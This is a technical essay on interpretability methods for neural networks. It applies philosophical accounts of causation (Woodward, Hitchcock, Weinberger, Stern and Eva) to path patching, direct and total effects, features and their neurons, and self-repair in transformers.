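*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026), a particle physics study, shows how to check. It examines a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from collisions, by whether a top quark started them. Four layers of four heads each process the particles, then two further attention blocks combine the result into a single vector for the classification. Using what they call path patching, Rai and Ganguly report average "direct effects" over 2,000 jets of +4.25 for a head in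 the first layer and +0.71 for a head in the last. On their scale, 0 means the patch changes nothing and 1 means it restores the clean value exactly.

Rai and Ganguly put a head's clean output into a run on a corrupted jet, "with all other components processing the corrupted input". They don't mention freezing or a receiver, and the procedure has no fourth run. Another measurement in the paper suggests that the other components are recomputed, although the quoted phrase could also mean that they keep their corrupted values. To measure one head's influence on a later one, Rai and Ganguly replace only the earlier head's output and record how much the later head's output changes, which it could not do if it were frozen. If they used the same kind of run for the "direct effects", which seems likely, these are total effects in the denoising direction.

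For the first-layer head the difference could be large, because twelve heads in the next three layers can change in response to the patch. None of the sixteen heads comes after the last-layer head, so there are none to freeze and its effect would stay at +0.71. All sixteen heads, including this one, affect the classification only through the two final attention blocks. The last-layer head's effect is direct if "direct" means "not through another of the sixteen heads". If the final blocks count as intermediates, all sixteen heads have a direct effect of zero.

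Rai and Ganguly use the scores to separate heads that carry information independently from heads that matter only in the context of others, and they call the first-layer head the "primary source". But total effects cannot distinguish these two kinds of head, because much of the +4.25 may come from what the later heads do with the signal. Their figure for the first-layer head's influence on the last-layer head has the same weakness, because it includes effects that pass through the layers between them.

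The scale of the scores also needs checking, because each score divides the change in the behaviour measure by the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, which averages only −0.068. If the scores are ratios of the reported averages, +4.25 corresponds to a change of about −0.29 in the logit difference and +0.71 to about −0.05. By comparison, the average logit differences for top-quark jets and other jets are about 6 apart. Both scores stayed positive when Rai and Ganguly corrupted the jets in another way (+3.78 and +0.66), so their signs are less likely to be an accident of the small denominator, but this doesn't settle whether the effects are direct.

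A further experiment could test the label by repeating the patch of the first-layer head with the twelve later heads frozen at their corrupted values and only the final attention blocks, the MLPs and the normalisation free to respond. If the score stayed near +4.25, the label would be right as Wang and colleagues use it. Any difference from +4.25 would be the part of the effect that depends on the later heads.

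## What philosophers require of a cause with several routes to its effect

In Hesslow's case, the birth-control pill raises the risk of thrombosis through a chemical in the blood and lowers it by preventing pregnancy. If the two influences are equally strong, women who take the pill get thrombosis as often as women who don't, although both routes operate. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1970s. A neural network has the same structure if disabling a component doesn't change the network's behaviour because another component makes up for the loss.

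Eberhardt, in *Direct Cause*, gives probabilities for a system of three variables in which two routes cancel. He attaches no story to them, but they fit Hesslow's, if we put up with absurdly high risks. Suppose the pill raises a woman's chance of not being pregnant from 21.88% to 68.75%, and the risk of thrombosis is as follows:

| | Not pregnant | Pregnant |
|---|---|---|
| No pill | 20% | 84% |
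| Pill | 60% | 92% |

The pill raises the risk in both columns, but it also moves many women from the right-hand column to the left-hand one, where the risk is lower. With the pill the overall risk is 0.6875 · 60% + 0.3125 · 92% = 70%. Without it the overall risk is 0.2188 · 20% + 0.7812 · 84%, which is also 70%.

### Why raising the probability is not enough

In probabilistic theories of causation, a cause raises the probability of its effect when certain background factors are held fixed. Ellery Eells worked out the most developed version, which Hitchcock (1993) summarises in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*. To judge whether smoking causes lung cancer, we hold fixed other factors that affect cancer, such as exposure to asbestos, but nothing that smoking brings about. If smoking causes cancer only by depositing pollutants in the lungs, holding the pollutants fixed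 would make smoking look harmless. Because the pill affects whether a woman becomes pregnant, this rule also forbids holding pregnancy fixed when judging the pill, so with the numbers above the pill is causally neutral.

Nancy Cartwright disagreed, and would hold pregnancy fixed for those women in whom the pill was not what prevented it. Weinberger reconstructs her reasoning in *Path-Specific Effects*. To find out what the pill does through the blood chemical, we must identify the women who have the chemical because of the pill. If chance determines who they are, their properties will not identify them, so we need to know what caused what in each woman.

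Eells objected to Cartwright's rule with an example about a telephone. Suppose that in 90% of cases your call makes my phone ring and I pick it up, and in the rest a device sets the phone off at random. During one series of calls, the device happens to go off every time. Under Cartwright's rule, we hold the ringing fixed because your calls did not produce it, so your calling appears irrelevant to my answering, even though calling me is a good way to get me to answer.

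Weinberger agrees that the example counts against Cartwright's rule, but he thinks both sides misplaced the problem. They treated the pill's two influences as a matter of variation among women, or of chance, and argued about whether that variation existed. On his account, both routes exist within each woman. The relevant question is how her risk would respond if the change from no pill to pill reached it by only one route, and one answers it using the equations that link the variables, since dividing the population more finely doesn't help.

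The small network supports his view. With a fixed input, it involves no population and no chance, so Eells and Cartwright have nothing to disagree about, but component a still influences the output by two routes.

### Total, direct and contributing causes

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward starts from manipulation. The idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, is that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way should be a way of changing E. Woodward distinguishes three kinds of cause. McCain (2015), in *Interventionism Defended*, quotes the definitions of the last two in full. Slightly shortened, with V for the set of variables under consideration, they are:

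- X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X alone changes Y.
- X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while further interventions hold all other variables in V fixed at some value.
- X is a contributing cause of Y if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y, and some intervention on X changes Y while all variables off that chain stay fixed at some value.

The two routes from a to y in the small network cancel exactly if the strength of the backup is raised from 0.7 to 1 and x stays at 1. Then b = 1 − a, and y stays at 1 whatever value an experimenter gives a, so a is not a total cause of y. But if the experimenter holds b at 0, lowering a from 1 to 0 lowers y from 1 to 0, so a is a direct cause. It is also a contributing cause, because the single arrow from a to y counts as a chain and b is not on it. The same three verdicts hold for the pill when V consists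 of the pill, pregnancy and thrombosis.

It matters here that x stays at 1. When x is 0, the backup outputs 0 whatever a does, and setting a to 1 raises y from 0 to 1. Hall (2006), in *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, describes a similar system of simple neurons. Neuron C makes D fire, and D makes E fire. Neuron A would make E fire through a further neuron, B, but C inhibits B. With 1 for firing and 0 for silence,

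E = B + D − B·D, D = C, B = A·(1 − C).

When A fires, E fires whether or not C does, but Hall still lists C as a total cause of E. That can only be right because A might not have fired, and then E would fire exactly when C did. So a network component with zero total effect on one prompt may still be a total cause of the behaviour on others.

Hall's other system shows how direct and contributing causes differ, which the small network doesn't show because a is both. In Hall's system, neuron C stimulates B, which stimulates E, but C also stimulates D, which cancels B's signal. E never fires, whatever C does, so C is not a total cause. It is not a direct cause either, since every route from C to E passes through B or D. But if we hold D silent, E fires exactly when C does, so C is a contributing cause.

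Woodward's interventions cannot isolate every route, though. The only alternative to the route from a through b is the direct arrow from a to the sum, and that arrow has no variable on it to hold fixed. Woodward has a special clause for this arrangement, which requires only that y change under some intervention on a, for some values of the other variables. Component a meets this condition because of the direct arrow, so meeting it does not show whether a affects y through b. Path patching can test that route because it intervenes on what passes along an arrow. With full backup, patching the route through b changes y from 1 to 2.

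### Net effects, component effects and their relation

In *A Tale of Two Effects*, Hitchcock (2001) adds to what he calls a "cottage industry" of arguments that there is more than one concept of causation. As Weinberger describes it, he distinguishes net effects, which include all routes, from component effects, which belong to a single route. A pill that prevents more thromboses than it produces has a net preventive effect, but it still promotes thrombosis through the blood chemical. If we are uneasy about answering yes or no when asked whether the pill causes thrombosis, it is because the question conflates the two concepts. In the network with full backup, a has no net effect on y but has a component effect along each of its two routes.

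This removes the apparent paradox, but Weinberger finds it incomplete because Hitchcock does not explain how the component effects relate to the net effect. In some models, a component effect is what Pearl calls a controlled direct effect, with one for each value the intermediate variable can take. In the table above, the pill's controlled direct effect is +40 percentage points for women who are not pregnant and +8 for those who are. Hitchcock does not say when each one matters.

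Weinberger gets rid of the choice by asking about a particular change. Take women who are not on the pill and imagine that they take it, while pregnancy goes on as if they hadn't. Then 21.88% of them face an increase of 40 points and the rest an increase of 8, which averages 15 points. He calls this the sufficient direct effect. Now take women who are on the pill and ask how much of their risk would go if they stopped, with pregnancy as rare as the pill had made it. This is the necessary direct effect, and it comes to 30 points, because more of these women are in the column where the pill does most harm. Indirect effects also come in two versions:

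| | Sufficient (pregnancy or pill use as it is without the pill) | Necessary (pregnancy or pill use as it is with the pill) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the pill | +15 | +30 |
| Indirect effect, through pregnancy | −30 | −15 |

Each diagonal sums to the total effect, which is zero. The sufficient direct effect plus the necessary indirect effect is 15 − 15, and the necessary direct effect plus the sufficient indirect effect is 30 − 30. Neither column sums to zero. Someone who looked only at the left column would conclude that the protective route is twice as strong as the harmful one, and would conclude the opposite from the right column alone.

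Weinberger therefore considers it misleading to treat path-specific effects as parts of a total effect. Each one describes what a route would transmit if a given change travelled by that route alone. The two interpretations agree only in additive systems, such as the last step of the small network. If the routes interact, the total effect has no unique division, even if a researcher converts the direct effects into percentages of credit.

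### What a null result leaves open

Weinberger notes in passing that a direct effect implies a direct cause, but not the reverse. A direct cause is an arrow in the causal graph. A direct effect is a quantity defined for a particular change in the cause, with the other variables at particular values, and it can be zero even when the arrow is there.

The words "at some value" in Woodward's definition allow a direct cause to make no difference in some circumstances. Eberhardt explains why the definition needs them. A full petrol tank makes no difference to whether a car starts if the battery is dead, but we would still call the fuel a direct cause of starting because it makes a difference when the battery is charged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill in which the flame equals the gas level times the igniter, where the igniter is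 1 if someone presses it and 0 if not. Turning up the gas does nothing while the igniter is at 0, but the graph still has an arrow from gas to flame because the gas level affects the flame when the igniter is at 1.

Path patching holds the other components at their values from one run. In the clean run of the OR gate, m, the copy of a, is 1. This keeps the output at 1 whatever the value of a, so the direct effect of a is zero. Woodward would count a as a direct cause, because a determines the output when m is held at 0.

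In this gate, patching in the opposite direction would reveal the connection, since the reference run has m at 0. But this doesn't work if, for example, m and n both copy a, and the output is 1 when at least two of a, m and n are 1. All three are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the reference run, so changing a alone leaves the other two in the majority, and the direct effect is zero in both directions. Yet if an experimenter sets m to 1 and n to 0, the output equals a.

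The claim "a has no direct influence on the output" is false here, even though m and n never differ in this network unless somebody interferes, because it is a claim about what is connected to what. It would also lead to wrong predictions as soon as someone disabled n. A researcher who only wants to describe normal operation may still have no use for a setting in which m and n differ.

Path patching freezes the other components at values they can be held at, so any nonzero direct effect satisfies Woodward's definition, even if that combination of values never occurs in normal operation. A null result covers only one of very many possible settings, so a single run can establish that a component is directly relevant but cannot rule out its direct relevance.

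How much we can conclude from a null result depends on where in the network the route ends. If it ends at the final sum, with a difference of logits as the measure and the scale factor frozen, the direct effect of a given replacement is the same whatever the other components output, so the OR gate's problem cannot arise. A zero then means only that the old and new outputs do not differ in the direction that separates the two answers, as with b in the small network, which is 0 in both runs. A replacement value from another prompt might still reveal an effect. If the route ends at a component inside the network, masking is possible. An attention head that already puts nearly all its weight on one position may hardly change when one of two signals pointing there disappears.

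Masking also differs from cancellation in how finely tuned the numbers have to be. If the backup in the small network had a strength of 0.99, the total effect of a would be −0.01. Eberhardt cites a theorem by Meek that exact cancellation has probability zero if the parameters are drawn from a smooth distribution. Trained parameters are not random draws, so the theorem gives only limited assurance about trained networks, and an experimenter with a cut-off for small effects would discard −0.01 anyway. In the OR gate, the effect is zero because of the shape of the function, so no fine tuning is needed.

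Averaging over prompts can also produce null results. Eberhardt constructs a system with three observed variables, x, y and z, and two hidden ones, u and v. In this system x is a direct cause of z, but no experiment on the observed variables can show it. When y and u are both 1, switching x on lowers the probability of z from 0.8 to 0.65 if v is 1 and raises it to 0.9 if v is 0. Since v is 1 in 40% of cases, the average probability with x on is 0.4 · 0.65 + 0.6 · 0.9 = 0.8, the same as with x off. For every other setting of the variables, x makes no difference to z except through y.

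The same thing can happen when v is the type of prompt and an attention head helps with one type but hurts with another. Eells distrusted averages for a related reason and called the average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept". That goes too far, since an average over prompts is a real quantity and often the one a researcher wants. But a head whose average effect is zero may still affect the output on individual prompts. Researchers can easily check this in a network by looking at the prompts separately.

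Woodward's standard is also a poor way to pick out important components, because almost every attention head at the last position of a transformer meets it. Each of these heads adds its output to the final stream. If a head can write at all in the direction that separates the two answers, some intervention on its output will change the logit difference, which makes the head a direct cause. The network's wiring is better evidence than any number of patching runs that a component, such as a head at an earlier position, is not a direct cause.

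### Relative to which variables?

Woodward defines causes relative to a set of variables, V, and Michael Strevens objected in 2007 that this makes causation depend on the perspective of whoever chooses the set. In the network with full backup, for example, if V contains only a and y, no intervention on a changes y, so a is not a cause of any kind. If we add b to V, a becomes both a direct and a contributing cause, though the network has not changed.

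Woodward replied in 2008 that the definition gives the conditions under which a set of variables *correctly represents* X as a contributing cause. X is a contributing cause without qualification if at least one such set exists. On this reading, the set of a, b and y is enough to establish a contributing cause, even though the smaller set fails to show the connection. Woodward accepts that whether X is a direct cause depends on the set of variables.

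As McCain explains, the reply works only if a contributing cause in one set of variables remains one in every larger set. Strevens denied this, using the example of a badly designed experiment. To find out whether bottled water causes heart disease, an experimenter feeds people salty food so that they drink more of it, and heart disease increases. Strevens holds that if the set contains only salt, water and heart disease, the feeding counts as an intervention on water, so water counts as a cause. When hardening of the arteries is added to the set, it becomes clear that the salt caused the increase.

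McCain replies that the feeding was never a proper intervention. Even with three variables, one could vary the salt while giving everyone the same amount of water, and heart disease would still change. This seems right about the example. McCain also argues that no example of this kind can succeed, partly because a variable that is not a direct cause in one set cannot become one in a larger set. But a becomes a direct cause of y when b is added to the set containing a and y, and x becomes a direct cause in Eberhardt's system when the hidden variables are included. The general argument therefore has a gap, though this doesn't show that Strevens was right.

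Interpretability researchers can avoid the problem in the salty food example by overwriting an activation directly, since this affects the output only through that activation. They run into the problem if they change a component by changing the prompt. In the network with full backup, overwriting a alone leaves y at 1, so a is not a total cause of y on the original input. Changing x from 1 to 0 makes a look like a total cause because both a and y go from 1 to 0, but b also receives x.

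Whether a cause is direct depends on how the network is described, and this relativity is harder to avoid. Suppose someone describes the small network in more detail by adding a node c between a and the sum, with c = a and y = c + b. The network still computes the same function, but a now reaches the output only through b and c. If both are frozen, the direct effect of a is 0 instead of −1, so a has become an indirect cause, though its total effect is unchanged. Wang and colleagues made a choice of this kind in their GPT-2 study when they froze the attention heads but not the MLPs.

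*Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends the relativity, arguing that Woodward should have kept it for contributing causes too. Knowledge of causes is supposed to tell us how to change things, which requires knowing which other variables to control. Someone who learns only that a is a contributing cause of y, and then sets a to 0 in the network with full backup, will see no change in y. The claim becomes useful when it specifies b as the component to hold fixed.

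## Stern's account of causal relevance, applied to path-specific interventions

In the small network, an experimenter can change component a while holding b fixed. Many of the things that researchers want to credit with a behaviour cannot be changed separately like this. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call a "feature": a single neuron, a direction in the space of a layer's activations, a node in a circuit, and an element of the dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-describes activations as combinations of a few elements out of many. The value of a direction is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. The activations make up this value rather than cause it, so the value supervenes on them, meaning that it cannot change unless at least one of them does. An experimenter who holds all the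 neurons in a layer fixed therefore holds the layer's features fixed too.

A test of whether a feature influences the output beyond its neurons can therefore have only one result. Philosophers of mind have long argued about what follows from results of this kind. Stern and Eva (2020), in *Antireductionist Interventionism*, offer an answer that uses the same causal graphs as path patching, with minds, minerals and cholesterol as examples. None of the journal articles listed on Duke University's page *Reuben E Stern* is about neural networks, and there seems to be no published application of the account to path patching. The application here is not Stern's own claim.

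### Kim's argument and Gebharter's version

Non-reductive physicalism holds that a person's brain state fixes what they decide, but that the decision is not identical to any brain state, since different brain states could realise the same decision. Jaegwon Kim argued that, on this view, decisions cause nothing. When someone decides to fetch a drink and walks to the refrigerator, their brain state is enough to produce the movement. If the decision caused it as well, the movement would have two sufficient causes, and Kim denied that effects systematically have more causes than they need. He concluded that decisions must be physical states if they cause anything.

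Stern and Eva apply this argument to any higher-level property that different lower-level properties can realise, though they grant that Kim may not have meant it so generally. A direction in activation space is a property of this kind, so the argument would apply to it too.

In *Causal Exclusion and Causal Bayes Nets*, Gebharter (2017) reconstructs the argument with a causal Bayes net, which combines a causal graph with a probability distribution over its variables. The graph and distribution must satisfy two conditions. The Markov condition requires each variable to be independent of everything that is not downstream of it, given the values of its parents. The minimality condition requires that deleting any arrow would violate the Markov condition. Gebharter argues that supervenience behaves formally like causation in such a net, so he also draws an arrow from a physical state to the mental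 state it fixes.

Let P₁ and P₂ be a person's physical states at two moments, and M₁ and M₂ the mental states they determine. Gebharter tests whether M₁ influences P₂ by asking whether P₂ still depends on M₁ when the other parents of P₂, including P₁, are held constant. But if P₁ is constant, so is M₁, which therefore cannot correlate with P₂. The arrow from M₁ to P₂ fails the test. The arrow from M₁ to M₂ also fails, because P₂ is a parent of M₂ and completely determines it.

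Kim's version of the exclusion argument assumes that physical effects have sufficient physical causes and that nothing has two sufficient causes. *Causal exclusion without physical completeness and no overdetermination* (Gebharter 2017) shows that the argument works without either assumption. It requires only that whenever a mental property causes a physical one, its physical base does too. This is hard to deny for a feature, since a direction can't affect later layers unless the neurons do.

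Gebharter's test is a test of direct influence. It is linked to Woodward's definition of a direct cause, which *How Occam's Razor Provides a Neat Definition of Direct Causation* (Gebharter and Schurz, 2014) derives from the theory of causal Bayes nets and Occam's razor, provided that suitable intervention variables exist. No such variable exists for M₁ if P₁ is held fixed. Gebharter also defines independence so that combinations of values that cannot occur count as cases of it. M₁ would therefore fail the test whatever the world was like, so its failure is not evidence in the way that a null experimental result is.

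### The reply: an arrow can be missing from one graph and present in another

Stern and Eva accept that M₁ has no effects in the graph over all four variables, but deny that it therefore has no effects in the world. Their example is again Hesslow's pill. Its two routes to thrombosis cancel exactly, so the pill and thrombosis are uncorrelated, and a graph over just those two variables needs no arrow. Adding pregnancy to the graph reveals the pill's influence. So a missing arrow in one legitimate graph does not prove that there is no causal relation.

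They contrast two principles, both of which state only what is necessary for causal relevance:

- Strict Causation Principle: X is causally relevant to Y only if *every* causally sufficient set of variables containing X and Y has an admissible graph with a directed path from X to Y.
- Weak Causation Principle: X is causally relevant to Y only if *some* causally sufficient set containing them has such a graph.

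A graph is admissible if it satisfies the Markov and minimality conditions. A set is causally sufficient if it contains every common cause of any two of its members. Without this requirement, ice cream and suntan lotion sales would look causally connected because the weather affects both. The strict principle wrongly implies that the pill is causally irrelevant, so Stern and Eva adopt the weak one.

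They then leave P₁ out. In the set {M₁, M₂}, M₁ and M₂ are correlated, and an admissible graph has an arrow from M₁ to M₂. In {M₁, M₂, P₂}, there is an arrow from M₁ to P₂. Both sets are causally sufficient by the ordinary definition, because P₁ is the base of M₁ rather than a cause of it, and so is not a common cause of variables in either set. M₁ therefore satisfies the weak principle. This does not prove that M₁ is causally relevant, but Stern argues elsewhere that if causes precede their effects, being a direct cause relative to some causally sufficient set is enough for relevance.

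The weak principle also supports crediting a component that has a direct effect but no total effect. In the network with full backup, though, adding b to the graph isn't enough to reveal an arrow from a to y, because y is always 1 when b responds normally and so doesn't correlate with anything. In Hesslow's case, some women happen to become pregnant despite taking the pill. A network has no such chance exceptions, so the experimenter has to create them by overwriting or freezing b, as path patching does.

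### Which variables may be left out?

A defender of Kim can object that P₁ should not be left out. If graphs may include supervenience, the rule about common causes should also cover common bases. Stern and Eva call this stricter rule e-parent sufficiency (an "e-parent" of a variable is either a direct cause of it or its immediate base). Since P₁ is the base of M₁ and also influences P₂, the rule requires the graph to include P₁, and M₁ again has no effects. The dispute is about which sets of variables are legitimate.

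Some cases favour the stricter rule. Total cholesterol is the sum of a high-density kind, which protects against heart disease, and a low-density kind, which promotes it. A person with 80 units of high-density and 120 of low-density cholesterol has the same total as a person with the reverse, but a much higher risk. Raising someone's total by 20 has no definite effect on their risk, because the effect depends on which kind we add. Kim's example is jade, a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A chemist who wants to predict how a piece of jade will behave needs to know which mineral it is.

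For such cases, Stern and Eva propose a rule called difference-maker sufficiency. A set may omit a common e-parent L of two of its members if one of those members screens L off from everything else in the set, meaning that once we know that member's value, L gives no further information about the other variables. Total cholesterol does not screen off its two parts from heart disease, so the set must include the parts. In Hilary Putnam's example of a square peg that fits a square hole but not a round one, the set can omit details about the peg's particles because the peg's size and shape already determine whether it fits.

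Whether M₁ screens off P₁ from M₂ is an empirical question, so on this rule nobody can rule out mental causation in advance. The answer can also differ from one effect to another. The two minerals in jade may differ in whether they scratch a steel nail, but they have the same effect on the price of jewellery if buyers can't tell them apart.

### A graded measure

The principles above give only a yes or a no. Eva and Stern (2017), in *Causal Explanatory Power*, measure how much a cause c explains an event e by how much less surprising e becomes when someone brings c about. They start from a formula by Schupbach and Sprenger and replace c with an intervention:

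ε(e, c) = [P(c|e) − P(c|¬e)] / [P(c|e) + P(c|¬e)]

E(e, c) = ε(e, do(c))

By Bayes' theorem, this is equal to

E = (p − q) / (p + q − 2pq)

where p is the probability of e if an intervention brings c about, and q is the probability of e beforehand. The measure runs from −1 to 1. The intervention matters because a falling barometer makes a storm less surprising without explaining it. If somebody forces the needle down, the probability of a storm stays the same, and E is zero.

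Eva and Stern also treat background knowledge as an intervention. If we know that Suzy was not pregnant, we set pregnancy to "no" in the model and then ask how far the pill explains her thrombosis. Selecting only the cases without pregnancy would also work here, but in other examples it creates spurious correlations between the causes of the variable we select on. An interpretability researcher who freezes a variable likewise sets it to its known value.

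To apply the measure to the small network, we keep x at 1 and flip a coin to set a to either its clean value 1 or its reference value 0. As before, we treat y as a logit difference and convert it into the probability of the right token. The event c is that a = 1, and e is that the network produces the right token.

| | Right token if a = 1 (p) | Right token if a = 0 | Average (q) | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
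| b responds | 0.731 | 0.668 | 0.700 | 0.08 |
| b frozen at 0 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.616 | 0.26 |

Component a explains the right answer about three times as well when b is frozen. If b fully backed up a, the upper score would be zero, as it is for the pill when we don't know whether the woman is pregnant.

The coin is necessary because, in an undisturbed run with x = 1, a is certain to be 1, so p equals q and E is zero. On a fixed prompt, E would be zero for every other component too. Eva and Stern accept that very likely causes have little explanatory power, and think this may capture our preference for citing abnormal causes. For a network, the score therefore depends on which alternatives the researcher allows. Eva and Stern leave the extension to systems with supervenience for future work, so the measure cannot yet divide credit between a feature and its neurons.

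### A feature and its neurons

Suppose that a in the small network is not a single number that the network stores but a direction in a layer of two neurons:

n₁ = 0.6 · x, n₂ = 0.8 · x, a = 0.6 · n₁ + 0.8 · n₂

In the clean run, the neurons are at 0.6 and 0.8, and a is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, as before. Activations of 1.4 and 0.2 would also give a = 1, so the same value of the feature has several realisations. We assume that b and the output depend on the neurons only through a.

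An experimenter can set a to 0 by moving both neurons to 0. This changes y by −0.3 if b responds and by −1 if b is frozen, as when a was a single component. Both effects are well defined because b is separate from the neurons. But no experiment can set a to 0 while the neurons stay at 0.6 and 0.8, because those activations constitute a = 1. The direct effect of a with its neurons frozen is therefore undefined, and reporting it as zero would wrongly imply that an experiment had found no effect.

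An experimenter can still freeze the rest of the layer by describing the layer in different coordinates. Geiger and colleagues point out that rotating the activation space gives new coordinates without losing any information. In this layer, the second coordinate would be g = 0.8 · n₁ − 0.6 · n₂. Together, a and g determine the values of both neurons. The experimenter can therefore freeze g and change a, which tests what a contributes apart from the other direction in the layer.

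On Stern and Eva's account, the feature can be causally relevant even though it has no influence beyond the neurons. When the experimenter holds the prompt fixed and chooses the value of a, the set {a, y} omits no common cause, and y changes with a. The neurons are also relevant, which does not make the feature less so. A researcher who finds an effect of −0.3 for both the feature and the pair of neurons has described one change in two ways, and should not add the effects or divide the credit between the feature and the neurons.

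### A head and the residual stream

The residual stream just after an attention head has written to it seems at first to be another higher-level variable. It is the sum of the earlier stream and the outputs of the heads in that layer, just as total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol. Those terms determine its value, and many combinations of them give the same sum.

Stern and Eva consider these formal marks necessary for supervenience but doubt that they are sufficient. If a light is on whenever its switch is at "dim" or "bright", the switch's position determines whether the light is on, and two positions give the same result, yet we would say that the switch *causes* the light to be on. One remedy they consider is to require that a variable and its base not be distinct in space and time. They don't commit to one method of distinguishing supervenience from causation, but they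 do take causes and effects to be things we can manipulate individually.

For a network, that last criterion settles the matter. The program stores the new stream as a vector, and a researcher can overwrite this vector while the head's output keeps its clean value. The stream is therefore a later node. (If "residual stream" meant the sum by definition, whatever vector later layers actually received, it would supervene on the terms.)

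To see what the tests give, let r be the stream after a has written to it. Nothing else has written to it, so r = a. Component b and the output take their input from r instead of directly from a:

b = 0.7 · x · (1 − r), y = r + b

| Change | Held fixed | y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| a from 1 to 0 | nothing | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| a from 1 to 0 | r at 1 | 1 | 0 |
| r from 1 to 0 | a at 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

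The zero in the second row shows that a is connected to the output only through r. Undisturbed runs could not have revealed this, because a and r always have the same value in them. The result could have been nonzero if, for example, b had received a through a separate connection.

Despite the zero, a is still causally relevant. By the weak principle, a component is relevant if it has a path to the output in some suitable set, and a has one through r. The −0.3 for r is the influence of a measured at a later point on the same path, not a further contribution. In a real transformer, overwriting the whole vector also replaces what earlier layers wrote there, so a large effect is not a reason to credit the head that wrote last.

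### Is relevance of this kind too cheap?

Gebharter is willing to leave the arrow from M₁ in the graph, but he argues that M₁ would still be "necessarily an inefficacious cause", because no change in it matters once its base is fixed. Stern and Eva's comparison with the pill doesn't fully answer this, because the pill's influence appears when we add a variable, while M₁ seems to have influence only as long as we leave one out. M₁ also fails the condition that McCain attached to Woodward's reply to Strevens, that a contributing cause in one set of variables must remain one in every larger set.

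This worry is more serious in a network, because almost any direction in a layer overlaps with the directions that later components use. In the example, no component reads the direction u = 0.8 · n₁ + 0.6 · n₂, which has the value 0.96 in the clean run. If an experimenter removes u by moving the neurons along its direction until u is 0, a falls from 1 to about 0.08 and y falls from 1 to about 0.724. The effect on y is −0.276, which is 92% of the effect of removing a. Relative to the set {u, y}, u therefore satisfies the weak principle, just as a does.

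Stern and Eva's best reply is difference-maker sufficiency. One freezes the feature and changes the neurons, since it is impossible to change the feature while the neurons are frozen. The table compares the two directions. In the last column, the neurons move a distance of 1 at right angles to the direction being tested.

| Direction | Effect of setting it to 0 | Effect of changing the neurons while it stays fixed |
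|---|---|---|
| a | −0.3 | 0 (neurons at 1.4 and 0.2) |
| u | −0.276 | −0.084 (neurons at 1.2 and 0) |

The value of a determines the output however the neurons realise it, like the size of Putnam's peg. The feature u is like total cholesterol, because the same value can produce different outputs depending on how the neurons realise it. To detect this difference, a researcher has to vary the rest of the layer too, instead of only moving the neurons along one line, where each value of the feature has just one realisation.

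The problem with this reply is that other directions in a real layer nearly always affect the output too, so no single feature screens off the neurons completely. Stern and Eva concede that, for the same reason, productivity would probably not count as a cause of growth, because the hours worked and the value of what people produced carry further information about growth. They suggest that violations of the screening-off condition may come in degrees. Taken literally, their rule also rejects every set that contains two features of the same layer, unless one feature fixes the other, because the neurons still carry information about each feature when the other is known. For networks, the rule would have to allow several features to screen off the neurons jointly.

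Gebharter's standard also has the drawback that patching would never find an efficacious cause in a network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates the algorithm that a network carries out from its implementation in matrix multiplications and hardware, and requires a representation to be a cause of the model's behaviour. If supervening on something else made a variable inefficacious, no feature could meet this requirement. Neither could a neuron, since its activation is a number that many physical states of a chip could realise. Someone could accept this result and hold that only the chip's physical states do anything, but they would still need another term to distinguish components that change the output from those that don't.

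Stern and Eva argue only that non-reductive physicalists need not accept that position, because causal Bayes nets don't determine which sets of variables are legitimate. *Bayesian Networks and Causal Ecumenism*, a separate rebuttal of Gebharter, also argues that such nets are compatible with causes at several levels. For interpretability, the defensible claim about a feature is that the output depends on the neurons through it, and supporting that claim requires varying the neurons while holding the feature fixed.

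## When direct and total influence disagree

In the small network, component a supplies the whole output, yet removing it lowers the output by only 0.3. Trained networks show similar gaps between direct and total effects, sometimes large enough to reverse the ranking of the components. How to interpret a gap depends on its cause, but different causes can produce the same direct and total effects. This can happen whether a later component compensates for the earlier one only after it is damaged or was already counteracting it before the damage.

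### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues met the problem in GPT-2 small when they disabled the name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. The backup heads started copying the name instead, and the negative name movers, which write against it, weakened. The label "backup" is a little misleading. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that these heads also copy names on ordinary text with nothing disabled, and that they start copying on the original task too if given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda suspect that several heads can do the job, and that the earliest one leaves a signal that suppresses the later ones.

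McGrath and colleagues named this behaviour the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They removed whole layers of their 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer takes away its own contribution and can also damage later layers that rely on it. When they removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, the direct contribution of attention layer 20 increased and partly compensated for the removal.

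To measure the response, they added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. In the middle of the network, where the response was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the response. At every layer after layer 13, the response was smaller on average than the loss.

These figures combine backup with a mechanism that McGrath and colleagues call erasure. Some late MLPs normally lower the logit of the most likely token, and they lower it less when an experimenter has already removed an attention layer that promotes it. By layer 23, almost the whole response came from such MLPs. Rushing and Nanda illustrate erasure with a later component that subtracts 0.7 of whatever an earlier one adds. This makes it easy to compare with the small network, where x is again 1:

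| Network | Run | a | Later component | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup: b = 0.7 · (1 − a) | clean | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | a removed | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Erasure: e = −0.7 · a | clean | 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| | a removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both networks, removing a has a direct effect of −1 and a total effect of −0.3, because the later component makes up 0.7. But the backup network keeps 70% of its output, while the erasure network loses all of it. So we can't work out how much of the behaviour survived just from knowing that the later component restored 70% of the loss. We also need to know what that component contributed before the removal.

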